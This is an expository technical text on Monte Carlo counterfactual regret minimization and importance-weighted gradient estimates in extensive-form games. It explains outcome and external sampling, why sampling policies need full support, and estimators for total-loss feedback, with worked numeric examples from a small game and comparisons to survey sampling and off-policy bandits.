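Their proof treats the player as drawing a complete plan before the episode. Each entry of the plan is 1 or 0 and averages to the corresponding entry of the policy from which the player drew the plan. The divisor must come from that policy because the drawn plan has an entry of 1 for every sequence on the path. Dividing by the plan's entries would leave the losses uncorrected, and the estimate for (x2, l) would average only 0.06.

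### Outcome sampling and external sampling

A method for computing equilibria already used the end-of-path estimate. Ordinary counterfactual regret minimization goes through the entire game tree in every iteration, which takes too long in large games. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, proposed looking at only a random part of the tree each time. They group the tree's leaves into blocks, which may overlap, draw one block per iteration, and divide the contribution of each leaf in it by the probability q that the drawn block contains that leaf. The values that the local learners receive are correct on average, by the same cancellation as before.

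In outcome sampling, each block is a single leaf, so an iteration follows one path. The weight of a leaf is

loss × probability that chance and the opponent lead there / q.

For L, u, l in the small game, this is 1 × 0.6 / 0.06 = 10. The 0.6 in the numerator is the opponent's probability of sending u. It cancels because q is the product of that probability and the player's own 0.1, so only the division by 0.1 remains. A program that simulates both players could also sample u more or less often than the opponent's policy prescribes. If it sampled u with probability 0.5, q would be 0.05 and the weight would be 0.6 / 0.05 = 12, which is still correct on average (0.05 × 12 = 0.6), but the program would have to know the 0.6. Lanctot and colleagues saw that this knowledge is unnecessary when the opponent plays their own policy, so they suggested outcome sampling for learning during actual play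 and compared it to Exp3.

Counterfactual regret minimization also needs an estimate of what follows each action. It passes the value up the path, multiplying by the player's own probability of each later action. After L, u, l, the estimate of 10 at x2 becomes 10 × 0.2 = 2 for L. The path L, u, r gives 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5 for L, and L, v, r gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. Weighted by the probabilities of these paths, the average is 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.2 = 0.44, the total loss from L found earlier. Farina and Sandholm's description of the update multiplies by the probability of the earlier action instead (here the 0.5 for L), but this appears to be a misprint, since the definition in their appendix uses the later one. Everything off the path gets a value of zero, so the learners there have nothing to update. Farina (2021), in *Monte-Carlo CFR and offline optimization techniques*, gives this as the reason for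 using such sparse estimates.

*Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) separates the gradient estimate from counterfactual regret minimization. It uses outcome sampling to estimate the whole gradient, and any regret-minimizing algorithm, including mirror descent, can then use that estimate. The player may choose actions with an arbitrary policy w, as long as the estimate divides by w's probability of the last sequence.

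External sampling draws actions only for chance and the opponent, and tries every action of the player whose gradient is being estimated. In the small game, it draws u with probability 0.6 and then records 0.5 for R, 1 for (x2, l) and 0.25 for (x2, r). If it draws v, it records 0.5 for R, 0 for (x3, l) and 1 for (x3, r). The averages are again the gradient entries. No division is needed, because q contains only the probabilities of chance and the opponent, which cancel completely. Since q doesn't include the player's own policy, some of that policy's probabilities could be zero.

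External sampling works only for a program that plays both sides, because it has to run the opponent's policy on every branch. Against a real opponent, the player sees only one branch. Farina and Sandholm point out that the player also cannot "freeze" a real opponent's policy while exploring, since the opponent may change it after every episode. In their experiments with outcome sampling, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm averaged 100 sampled paths for each gradient estimate, which also requires the opponent's policy to stay fixed for all 100.

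External sampling can be a good compromise for programs that do control both sides. Lanctot and colleagues timed the methods on a version of the bidding game Goofspiel with 98.3 million histories. One iteration took 110 seconds with a full traversal, 150 milliseconds with external sampling and 150 microseconds with outcome sampling. Variants of this family of methods, called Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimization, later produced the initial strategies of the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus.

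### When another policy picks the actions

The player can choose actions with a different policy from the one it is learning, for example to explore more than the learned policy would. In *Generalized Bandit Regret Minimizer Framework in Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Game*, Meng and Gao (2022) separate the two by passing the learning rule's output through an exploration step before the player uses it.

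The player now visits (x,a) with probability proportional to w(x,a), where w is the sampling policy in sequence form, so the estimate must divide by w(x,a). Suppose the player in the small game picks every action with probability one half while still learning about the current policy μ. The path L, u, l then has probability 0.15. Dividing the loss by w(x2, l) = 0.25 gives 4, which averages to the correct 0.6. Dividing by μ(x2, l) = 0.1 would give 10 and an average of 1.5. The same mistake at (x2, r) would lower the average from 0.15 to about 0.09, because the sampling policy plays r less often than μ does. The player would therefore overestimate the loss from l and underestimate the loss from r.

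With a separate sampling policy, the estimated loss of the policy being learned, μ, is still correct on average, but it no longer equals the observed loss. After L, u, l, the estimate is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, although the player lost 1.

A common way to explore is to toss a coin before the episode to choose which of two policies to use throughout it, which Farina and Sandholm call "upfront flipping". Suppose the two are the current policy and an exploring policy that chooses L with probability 0.8 and either action at x2 and x3 with probability 0.5. The current policy's entry for (x2, l) is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the exploring policy's is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With a fair coin, the right divisor is the average of these products, 0.25. The path L, u, l has probability 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the estimate of 1 / 0.25 = 4 contributes 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 to the expectation.

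Averaging the two policies at each information set and then multiplying gives the wrong probability. The averages are 0.65 for L and 0.35 for l, their product is 0.2275, and the resulting estimate would average about 0.66. The error arises because the exploring policy chooses L more often, so once the player is at x2, tails is more likely than heads, and the probability of l there is 0.25 / 0.65, or about 0.38, rather than 0.35. The product of the averages would be correct if the player tossed a new coin at every decision. Averaging policies A and B in the first section went wrong for the same reason, and averaging in the sequence form again fixes the problem.

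The player can get the same path probabilities without tossing a coin in advance. Farina and Sandholm's second method keeps two running products, one for each policy, and chooses each action in proportion to their weighted average. After L, the products are 0.5 and 0.8. The weight for l is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the weight for r is 0.4, so the player picks l with probability 0.25 / 0.65, as above. Both methods use the same divisor, but the second performed significantly better in their poker experiments.

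A player who tossed a coin to choose a policy could instead divide by the product for the selected policy. This is also unbiased if both policies give every action a positive probability. But suppose the current policy never plays l at x2. The path L, u, l can then occur only after tails, when the player uses the exploring policy, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. Dividing by the exploring policy's product of 0.4 gives an estimate of 2.5 on this path and an average of 0.3, half the true value. Dividing by the average of the two policies' products, 0.2, gives an estimate of 5 and the correct average of 0.6.

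## Why every action must keep positive probability

Suppose the player in the small game always answers u with r at x2, but still chooses L half the time and splits evenly between l and r at x3. The gradient entry for (x2, l) is still 0.6, because the gradient doesn't depend on the player's own policy. But the player never plays l at x2, so the estimate of this entry is 0 in every episode, rather than 0.6 on average.

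The mean of the estimate is exactly 0.6 for every positive probability of l, however small, and drops to 0 only when that probability is zero.

| Probability of l at x2 | Probability of the path L, u, l | Estimate on that path | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.006 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 0.002 | 0.0006 | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

A program that computes the estimate won't crash either. It divides only by the entries of sequences on the path, which are positive because the player has just played them. The error is easy to miss because the division by zero occurs only in the proof. The error affects only the entries with probability zero. For (x2, r), the player now records 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 with probability 0.3, which still averages to the correct 0.15.

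### No other estimator can repair it

If the player never plays l at x2, no formula can give an unbiased estimate of that action's entry in every game. Suppose a second game differs from the first only in the loss for l at x2, which is 0 instead of 1, and the opponent sends u with probability 0.6 in both. The player then sees the same paths and losses with the same probabilities in both games. An estimate depends only on what the player has seen and possibly some random numbers, so it has the same mean m in both. The true entry is 0.6 in the first game and 0 in the second, so m must be wrong in at least one of them.

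The two errors, |m − 0.6| and |m|, add up to at least 0.6, so one of them is at least 0.3. This bound doesn't depend on the number of episodes, so running more episodes without l doesn't lower it.

A player who knows that losses lie between 0 and 1 can at least limit the error to 0.3. They assume that l has a loss of 0.5 and record 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for it whenever they reach x2. They reach x2 with probability 0.3, so the estimate averages 0.3. The true entry must be between 0 and 0.6, so this average is off by at most 0.3.

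*A General Design-Based Framework and Estimator for Randomized Experiments* (2022) uses a similar pair to prove that experiments need positive probabilities. Its two possible outcome functions look the same under the experimental design, but the effects researchers want to measure are very different. Outcomes there have no fixed upper limit, so the bias can be arbitrarily large, at least for estimators that change at a bounded rate as the data change. In *A systematic investigation of classical causal inference strategies under mis-specification*, Karwa and Airoldi (2018) give a more direct argument about experiments on networks, where one person's treatment can affect another's outcome. They point out that researchers never observe an outcome with probability zero, so no estimator of it can be unbiased.

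An action with probability zero is different from one that hasn't come up yet. If the player plays l at x2 with probability 0.02, the path L, u, l has probability 0.006 and never occurs in about 55% of runs of 100 episodes. The estimate for (x2, l) is then 0 throughout the run, as it would be if l had probability zero. But in the other runs the player records at least one 100, and the average over all runs is still 0.6. *Positivity* (2022), which discusses the same distinction in causal inference, calls a zero probability a problem of identifiability and a zero by chance a problem of estimability, which is the only one of the two that more data can solve.

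### The same condition in surveys

Statisticians have long used this correction in surveys. It is named after Horvitz and Thompson, who described it in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952), though Berger and Tillé (2009) also credit a 1951 paper by Narain. Suppose three farms harvest 10, 20 and 70 tonnes, and a surveyor visits each with probability one half. If the surveyor divides each harvest they see by 0.5 and adds the results, the sum averages 100 tonnes, the correct total. If they never visit the largest farm, the sum averages 30 tonnes.

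In *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, Aronow and Samii require each unit's probability of entering the sample to be positive and known to the statistician. They add that no unbiased estimate of the total is possible otherwise. Estimating the variance also requires every pair of units to have a positive probability of appearing together. A player can't meet this pairwise requirement within one episode, since no path contains both l and r at x2. The player doesn't need to, because the gradient is a list of separate entries.

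A surveyor would divide the loss at (x2, l) by the probability of the whole path, 0.06 under the original policy, and get an average of 1, which is the loss itself. The player divides only by their own part of that probability, 0.1, and gets an average of 0.6, which is the loss times the probability of u. The opponent's probabilities don't have to be positive because the player never divides by them.

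### Which probabilities have to be positive

Full support means that every entry of the player's sequence-form policy is positive. Since each entry is a product, a single zero early in the tree hides everything below it. If the player never chooses L, all four entries at x2 and x3 are zero, whatever the player plans to do there. The estimates then miss true entries of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.4. (The fourth estimate, for l at x3, is correct only because the true entry happens to be 0.)

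To confirm full support, the player only has to check that the last sequence on each path has a positive entry. The entries at an information set add up to the entry of the sequence that leads there, so if the last entry on a path is positive, all the earlier ones are too.

The opponent and chance can each give any action zero probability without causing bias. For example, if the opponent always sends u, the player never reaches x3 and records zeros there, which is correct because the true entries are also 0.

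*Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization (VR-MCCFR)* (2018) and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) both require a sampling policy to give every action a positive probability at every history, including the opponent's actions. However, the regret theorem that the 2021 paper takes from Lanctot and colleagues covers only leaves that chance and the opponent can reach. For those leaves, positive probability is not enough, because the theorem requires the sampling probability to stay above some fixed δ in every episode.

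*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) adds exploration only for the player whose values the program is updating. With probability ε, that player picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise follows the current policy. The opponent always follows its current policy. In the small game with ε = 0.1, a player whose current policy never plays l at x2 would still play it with probability 0.05. The path L, u, l would have probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.015 and an estimate of 1 / 0.025 = 40, so the average would again be 0.015 × 40 = 0.6.

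If a program controls both sides and samples the opponent's actions from a substitute policy, that policy must give positive probability to every action the opponent's real policy uses. If the program never samples u, it never reaches x2, although the true entries there are positive.

Farina and Sandholm point out that an adversarial environment may keep some of the player's decision points hidden forever, however much the player explores. Their regret guarantee still holds because the hidden parts add nothing to any policy's loss in those episodes, so the player can't regret ignoring them. But the player should be ready to try every action at x3 even if the opponent has always sent u, because the opponent may start sending v at any time.

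### Learning a policy that contains zeros

Only the sampling policy must give every action positive probability, so the policy being learned may contain zeros. Regret matching, the rule that counterfactual regret minimization usually applies at each information set, often produces them. It plays each action in proportion to its accumulated regret and gives any action with negative regret probability zero. For example, three actions with regrets of 3, 1 and −2 get probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) combines this rule with a sampling policy that picks a random action with probability ε, so the third action would still be sampled.

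Farina and Sandholm's mixture of the learned policy and an exploring policy works the same way. If the exploring policy has weight β and full support, each entry of the mixture is at least β times the exploring policy's entry, even where the learned policy's entry is zero. The sampling policy in Farina and colleagues' version of outcome sampling must also have full support, because their error bound contains the largest value of 1/w(x,a), although they call the policy "arbitrary".

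Less support is enough to evaluate a single policy. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) study recommender systems and similar programs that learn from logs of past decisions. They define full support relative to a target policy, so the logging policy must use every action that the target uses. In the small game, a player who never plays l at x2 can still estimate the loss of the plan with L, r and l without bias, because that plan doesn't use l at x2 either. A player who wants to search among all policies must play every action with positive probability.

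*Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) also states the condition relative to a target policy, requiring the sampling policy to give positive probability to every complete path that is possible under the target. This is enough to evaluate the target as a whole, but not to improve it. To learn whether l would be better than r at x2, the player needs an estimate for l, even if the target never plays it.

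### What extra knowledge can replace

The impossibility proof assumes that the player has no other information about the loss for l. With full feedback or external sampling, the player's own policy can give l zero probability, though *ESCHER* (2022) notes that external sampling requires a way to simulate the game (a forward model).

Knowing the losses can also be enough. If the player knows from the rules that l at x2 has a loss of 1, they only have to find out how often the opponent sends u. They can record 1 / 0.5 = 2 for (x2, l) every time they reach x2, whichever action they play there. They reach x2 with probability 0.3, so the average is 0.6. This requires a positive probability of reaching x2, but not of playing l. If losses never change and each information set contains only one state, the player could also have learned this loss from a single past visit to (x2, l).

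In poker, knowing the rules is not enough to calculate the gradient entry for an action the player never takes. Suppose the player with a pair of kings now always folds when facing a bet. They know that calling costs 1 against a strong hand and 0 against a weak one, and they see that the opponent bets with probability 0.44. But they don't see that 0.3 of this comes from strong hands and 0.14 from bluffs, so they can't calculate the entry of 0.3 for calling. If the opponent had to show their cards after every hand, the player could calculate it without ever calling.

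Other methods rely on assumptions about how losses are related. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) deals with logs from policies that may be deterministic in some contexts. Its method compares two actions in a context if the logging policy chose both of them in nearby contexts. For instance, if a bank grants loans only above a certain credit score, applicants just above and just below the cutoff are almost identical. Information sets in a game generally have no such neighbors, unless we assume that similar hands have similar losses.

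Sachdeva and colleagues propose three remedies for logs with missing actions. The first fills in a guessed reward, which removes the bias only if the guess is right on average. The second limits how much the learned policy may rely on the missing actions, which they found particularly effective. The third forbids those actions, so that the estimate is unbiased for the smaller problem without them. In the small game, forbidding l at x2 would not change the lowest possible expected loss, because the best response never uses l. Forbidding r at x2 would raise that loss from 0.15 to 0.5, since the player would then do best by choosing R.

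(With total-loss feedback, the plans that the player tries must satisfy a different condition, which concerns the directions they span.)

### What the bias does to learning

An action with zero probability gets an estimate of zero in every episode, and averaging over more episodes doesn't remove the error. The action always looks as good as possible if the estimates are of losses, and as bad as possible if they are of rewards. The table compares the two cases at x2, where r is the better action and the reward is 1 minus the loss.

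| Action never played at x2 | Scale | True entries for l and r | Mean estimates for l and r |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | losses | 0.6 and 0.15 | 0 and 0.15 |
| l | rewards | 0 and 0.45 | 0 and 0.45 |
| r | losses | 0.6 and 0.15 | 0.6 and 0 |
| r | rewards | 0 and 0.45 | 0 and 0 |

If the player never plays the bad action l, l wrongly looks better than r under the loss estimates, while the reward estimates happen to be exactly right. If the player never plays the good action r, r looks better than it is under the loss estimates but still correctly ranks first. The reward estimates are then the same for both actions, so the player has no reason to try r.

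If every action has positive probability, subtracting a constant c from the loss at each of the five endings of the small game does not change how policies compare on average. But an action with zero probability still gets an estimate of zero, which now corresponds to a loss of c. The player therefore treats l at x2 as if its loss were c, so choosing c amounts to guessing the loss of an action they have never tried.

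When an action has zero probability, the mean of the estimate also depends on when the player records losses. In the variant where L costs an immediate 0.1, the plan that plays L and then l at both x2 and x3 has an expected loss of 0.7. If the player never plays l at x2, the step-by-step estimate of this plan averages 0.1, because the player still records the immediate loss on choosing L. The end-of-path estimate averages only 0.04, because the player never records the part of the 0.1 that belongs to paths through l at x2. Under full support, the two estimates have the same mean.

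Sachdeva and colleagues give a general formula for the bias: on average, the estimated reward of a target policy leaves out the expected reward it would earn from actions missing in the log. They stress that cutting off large estimates doesn't help, because the error is bias rather than noise. In their example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy earns −0.1 and a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy uses missing actions at least 60% of the time, a learner may choose it even with unlimited data. For instance, if −0.6 of its −0.7 comes from missing actions, the estimate includes only the remaining −0.1, and the two policies look equally good.

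According to their theorem, the damage can be as large as the range of rewards times the share of missing actions. In the printed proof, the missing actions are the best ones and the learner wrongly ignores them, but one step holds only if the lowest reward isn't negative. For rewards between −1 and 0, as in their example, the construction has to be reversed so the missing actions are the worst ones. If all logged actions earn 0 and all missing ones earn −1, every policy has an estimated reward of 0, and the learner may choose the policy that uses missing actions most.

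### Actions that never come back

The bias matters more when the learning rule can't make the missing action's probability positive again. Suppose the gambler with two slot machines, where red's loss is 0.3 and blue's is 0.6, currently always plays blue. Exp3 and similar rules multiply each action's probability by a factor such as exp(−η × estimated loss), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Red's probability is zero, so multiplying it by any finite factor leaves it at zero. The gambler plays blue forever and accumulates a regret of 0.3 per round, or 300 after a thousand rounds.

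On a tree, an action whose probability reaches zero also stays at zero when mirror descent uses an entropy regularizer, the sum of w log w over all entries. The term that penalizes large moves then contains w′ log(w′/w) for each entry, where w is the current value and w′ is the new one. If w is zero, this is infinite for every positive w′, so no estimated gradient, however favorable, can bring the action back. This holds whether the player records losses or rewards.

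Projected gradient descent subtracts η times the estimate and then moves to the nearest valid policy. With η = 0.1, the step takes the gambler who always plays blue from probabilities of 0 for red and 1 for blue to the values 0 and 0.94. The nearest valid pair is 0.03 and 0.97, so the gambler can play red again. With rewards of 0.7 for red and 0.4 for blue, the step adds η times the estimate instead and leads to 0 and 1.04. The nearest valid pair is then 0 and 1, so the gambler keeps playing only blue.

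Regret matching behaves similarly. Suppose the player who never plays l at x2 uses this method without extra exploration. After the path L, u, r, the estimated loss is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 for r and 0 for l, so the regret for l rises by 0.5 and the player may soon play l again. With rewards instead of losses, the estimate is 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 for r and 0 for l, so the regret for l falls by 1.5.

Bringing an action back this way is also no substitute for keeping it in play. If red has probability 0.03, the gambler's first play of it gives an estimate of 0.3 / 0.03 = 10. The next gradient step subtracts 1 from red's probability, which returns it to zero even though red is the better machine.

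### Equilibria that exclude actions

The need for full support conflicts with the goal of reaching an equilibrium, because many equilibria exclude actions. If one action is worse for the player than another at an information set that play reaches, an equilibrium policy can't use it, since the player could do better by moving its probability to the better action. This conflict doesn't arise in rock-paper-scissors, where each action has probability 1/3 in equilibrium. But in the small game, the player's equilibrium policy is L, then r at x2 and l at x3, so three of its six entries are zero. The opponent always sends u.

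A player who follows this policy exactly sees the path L, u, r and a loss of 0.25 in every episode. Their estimate is 0.25 for (x2, r) and 0 everywhere else, although the true entries are 0.5 for R and 1 for (x2, l). A projected gradient step would therefore move the player away from the equilibrium. A multiplicative rule would stay there, but it would also stay at "always R", which has twice the loss, so the fact that a rule stays at a policy doesn't show that the policy is good.

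The player can instead get close to the equilibrium, for example by giving each of the three excluded actions a probability of 0.01 at its information set. Every estimate is then unbiased, and the expected loss against "always u" rises from 0.25 to about 0.26. With a probability of 0.001, the extra loss would be only about 0.001, but the estimate for l at x2 would be about 1,000 whenever the player tried it. With a probability of zero, there would be no extra loss, but the player would get no information about the excluded actions.

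A separate sampling policy lets the player learn a policy that assigns some actions zero probability, but the player then plays a different policy from the one they learn. This is acceptable if they only want a good policy at the end. Last-iterate convergence requires the policies they play to approach an equilibrium, so exploration has to shrink over time.

Playing close to equilibrium can slow learning even when no action has probability zero. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) considers a set of games with two actions per player in which the maximizing player's only equilibrium policy is to choose each action half the time. Against this policy, both of the other player's actions have an expected loss of 0.5 in every game, so the true gradient entries are equal. The other player's equilibrium policy depends on the game, but their losses no longer help them find out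 which game it is, even though their gradient estimates are unbiased.

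## When only the total loss is reported

A player who sees only the total loss can't use the estimator described so far, because they don't know where the loss arose. But they know which sequences each plan contained, and plans overlap, so they can work out what each action contributes from the losses of different plans. Farina and colleagues built an estimator on this idea.

### Undoing the overlap between plans

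In sequence form, a plan y is a vector of zeros and ones. The small game has five distinct plans, because the choices at x2 and x3 make no difference after R. If the player draws each action independently from the current policy, the plans have these probabilities:

| Plan | Sequences with entry 1 | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lll | L, (x2, l), (x3, l) | 0.05 | 0.6 |
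| Llr | L, (x2, l), (x3, r) | 0.05 | 1 |
| Lrl | L, (x2, r), (x3, l) | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Lrr | L, (x2, r), (x3, r) | 0.2 | 0.55 |

Suppose the player forms a vector with the reported loss in the entry of every sequence in the drawn plan y and zero elsewhere. The expected loss of plan y is yᵀg, so the vector's expected value is Cg, where C = E[yyᵀ]. The entry of C for two sequences is the probability that the drawn plan contains both.

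| | L | R | x2, l | x2, r | x3, l | x3, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| R | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, l | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| x2, r | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x3, l | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| x3, r | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The diagonal of C is the sequence-form policy, and the other entries describe the overlap, which distorts the record. For (x2, l), the record averages 0.08, with 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 from x2 and 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 from x3. To recover the gradient, the player has to undo the multiplication by C.

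C has no ordinary inverse, because the rows for (x2, l) and (x2, r) add up to the row for L, as do the two rows for x3. The same equations hold for every sequence-form policy, so the plans span only four of the six dimensions. Farina and colleagues therefore use a generalized inverse, which is any matrix C⁻ with CC⁻C = C. Their basic estimate is

ĝ = (reported loss) · C⁻y.

Its mean is C⁻Cg. If the plans the player might draw span the space of all plans, every policy z can be written as Cv for some vector v. Since C is symmetric, the estimated loss of z then averages

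zᵀC⁻Cg = vᵀCC⁻Cg = vᵀCg = zᵀg,

which is the true expected loss. Dani, Kakade and Hayes had used this kind of estimate in 2008, and the generalized inverse extends it to decision sets that don't fill their space.

When there is only one decision, each plan is a single action, and C has the action probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by the inverse of C divides the loss by the probability of the chosen action, which gives the Exp3 estimate. Farina and colleagues write that in a larger tree the estimate is much more complicated and no longer relies on an importance-sampling argument.

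In the small game, this generalized inverse still divides losses by probabilities. After R, it gives loss / 0.5 for R. After a plan with L, the player divides the loss by μ(x,a) for the chosen action at each of x2 and x3, then subtracts the loss from all four entries at x2 and x3. The divisions alone would count the total loss at both information sets, so the estimated loss of every plan with L would be 0.44 too high on average. The subtraction removes exactly this excess. For Lrl and a loss of 0.25, the estimate is 0.25 / 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.375 for (x2, r), 0.25 / 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.75 for (x3, l), and −0.25 for each of the two actions the plan doesn't use.

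As with trajectory feedback, the estimated loss of the current policy equals the loss the player has just suffered. Here it is −0.025 + 0.15 + 0.1875 − 0.0625 = 0.25.

### Exact for comparisons, not for single entries

The mean estimate differs from the gradient, although it gives every policy the right expected loss:

| Sequence | Gradient | Mean of the basic estimate | Mean of the final estimate |
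|---|---|---|---|
| (x1, L) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (x1, R) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| (x2, l) | 0.6 | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| (x2, r) | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| (x3, l) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| (x3, r) | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.92 |

The basic estimate is 0.02 too low for both actions at x2 and 0.02 too high for both at x3. Every plan with L uses one action at x2 and one at x3, so the errors cancel. Total losses can't determine the individual entries, since several gradients give the same losses for all plans. Another generalized inverse might change the entries, but not the estimated loss of any policy.

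The last column includes another vector, b. Farina and colleagues add it because their regret bound for mirror descent requires non-negative estimates. If the sampled plan includes L, b adds 2 to the entry for L and 1 to each entry at x2 and x3. If the plan is R, b adds 4 to the entry for R. With b included, the estimate for Lrl is 2 for L, 0.75 and 1.375 at x2, and 1.75 and 0.75 at x3.

On average, b raises the estimated loss of every policy by 2, one less than the number of information sets. The final estimate is therefore unbiased only for differences in loss between policies, which is sufficient for mirror descent.

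### Which plans the player must try

The plans with positive probability must span the space of all plans. In the small game, R, Lll, Lrl and Llr are enough. The player can leave out Lrr because its vector is Lrl + Llr − Lll, so its expected loss is 0.15 + 1 − 0.6 = 0.55.

The plans R, Lll and Lrr are not enough when only the total loss is reported, although together they contain all six sequences. They would be enough with trajectory feedback. For example, if each plan has probability 1/3, the player reaches x2 and plays l with probability 0.2 and then records 1 / (1/3) = 3. The average is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is correct.

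With total-loss feedback, no estimator can make up for the missing plans. Suppose the opponent sends u and v with probability one half each, and compare the small game with a second game in which the losses for l at x2 and l at x3 are swapped. In both games, Lll has a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability. R and Lrr don't use l, so their losses are the same in both games. But the expected loss of Lrl is 0.125 in the original game and 0.625 in the second. A player who tries only R, Lll and Lrr therefore can't tell the games apart from the total loss, whereas a player who sees the path can tell immediately whether the loss of 1 follows u or v.

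If the plans the player tries span the whole space, every sequence must appear in at least one of them. If a sequence appears in none of them, its entry is zero in each of those plans and in every linear combination of them. But at least one plan in the game has a 1 in that entry, so the plans the player tries can't span the whole space.

Spanning can require many more plans than covering every sequence. In the version with ten signals, three plans cover all 22 sequences: R, L with l everywhere, and L with r everywhere. Spanning requires 12 plans, one more than the 11 dimensions in which policies can differ. This is still far fewer than the 1,025 plans in the game.

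A player meets both conditions by drawing an action independently at every information set from a policy with full support, because every plan then has positive probability. Drawing R, Lll and Lrr with probability 1/3 each gives the same sequence-form policy as choosing L with probability 2/3 and then mixing equally and independently at x2 and x3. The two methods have the same expected loss against every opponent, but only the independent draws let the player learn from total losses.

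If the player is told the expected loss of a whole policy instead of the outcome of one drawn plan, it can explore without moving far from its current policy. In *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each player uses its current policy in about half the rounds of a phase and shifts it slightly towards a member of a spanning set in the others. In the small game, the current policy loses 0.47 and a mixture of 90% current policy and 10% Lll loses 0.483, so the player can calculate the loss of Lll as (0.483 − 0.9 × 0.47) / 0.1 = 0.6. Dividing by a small weight would also magnify the effect of any change in the opponent's policy, but the opponent's shifts during the phase are equally small.

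### Regret and running time

Farina and colleagues feed their final estimates into mirror descent. For every fixed policy z, they prove that the expected regret after T episodes is at most

2(φ(z) + √(3D)) · |Σ|^(3/2) · √T,

where |Σ| is the number of sequences, D is the depth of the tree and φ(z) is the value of the regularizer at z. The entries of the estimate can be arbitrarily large, so the proof measures them with a norm that changes with the current policy. The learning rate depends on T, which means that the player has to know the number of episodes in advance.

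The bound has the right order in T but is loose for small games. For the best plan in the example, it is roughly 360√T. Regret can't exceed 1 per episode, so the bound is informative only after about 130,000 episodes.

The player can compute the loss estimate in one pass through the tree, without writing down C or its generalized inverse, and the time per episode is proportional to the number of sequences. Farina and colleagues knew of only one earlier method that combined polynomial time per episode with regret of about √T, a general method by Abernethy, Hazan and Rakhlin from 2008. Its regret bound is of order √(T log T), and each episode requires an eigendecomposition, which takes time cubic in the number of sequences.

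Both guarantees cover only pseudoregret, so two players who use such a method against each other may fail to approach an equilibrium. Farina and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the method instead to learn how to exploit an opponent who doesn't adapt between episodes.

### Experiments

They tested that case on four games: a small matrix game, Kuhn poker (a three-card game with one round of betting), the bidding game Goofspiel, and Leduc poker, which has six cards and two rounds of betting. The first player has 13 sequences in Kuhn poker, 262 in Goofspiel and 337 in Leduc. The main text describes Goofspiel with three cards per player and the appendix with four, but 262 sequences are too few for four cards. The opponent always played the same equilibrium policy, and regret was the loss relative to a best response to that policy.

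Farina and colleagues compared their method with the 2008 algorithm and an online form of outcome sampling, which had the advantage of seeing the path and the opponent's actions. They ran each algorithm 100 times. After trying factors from 0.5 to 10 on the two larger games, they multiplied the theoretical learning rate by 5 for their own method and by 2 for the 2008 algorithm.

The new method had lower regret than the 2008 algorithm throughout the runs in all four games. This is partly because the runs had a fixed duration (three hours in Leduc poker), and one iteration of the older algorithm took about a thousand times as long in the two larger games. The older algorithm also had numerical problems as the games got larger. A fixed duration is a fair test for a program that can play as fast as it can compute, but against a human opponent the number of episodes would matter more than computing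 time.

The new method also beat outcome sampling in the matrix game and Kuhn poker, despite having less information, but outcome sampling had lower regret in Goofspiel and Leduc poker. Seeing the path may help more in deeper games, where the total loss combines the results of more decisions, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

In 2021, Farina and colleagues considered it an open problem to achieve regret of about √T with high probability in polynomial time, except in a few simple settings. Lee, Luo and colleagues had already announced a general, efficient algorithm with a high-probability guarantee in *Bias no more* (2020). But the algorithm's regret bound grows quickly with the number of dimensions, and the proof covers continuous decision sets rather than a player who must submit one of finitely many plans.

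Maiti, Fan, Farina and colleagues (2025) solved the problem for plans in *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs*. They treat a plan as a route through a network. In the small game, a plan with L can be a route through a choice at x2 and then a choice at x3, even though actual play would reach only one of them.

Their estimator again divides by probabilities. For example, a commuter takes one of two roads to a bridge, with losses of 0.1 and 0.3, then one of two roads from it, with losses of 0.2 and 0.4. They pick each road with probability one half and learn only the total loss. The total averages 0.4 when they take the 0.1 road before the bridge, and 0.6 when they take the 0.4 road after it. Adding these averages gives 1, which includes an extra average loss for each part of the journey. Subtracting the average total at the bridge, 0.5, leaves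 0.5, the correct loss for this pair of roads. This works only if the choice after the bridge is independent of the choice before it.

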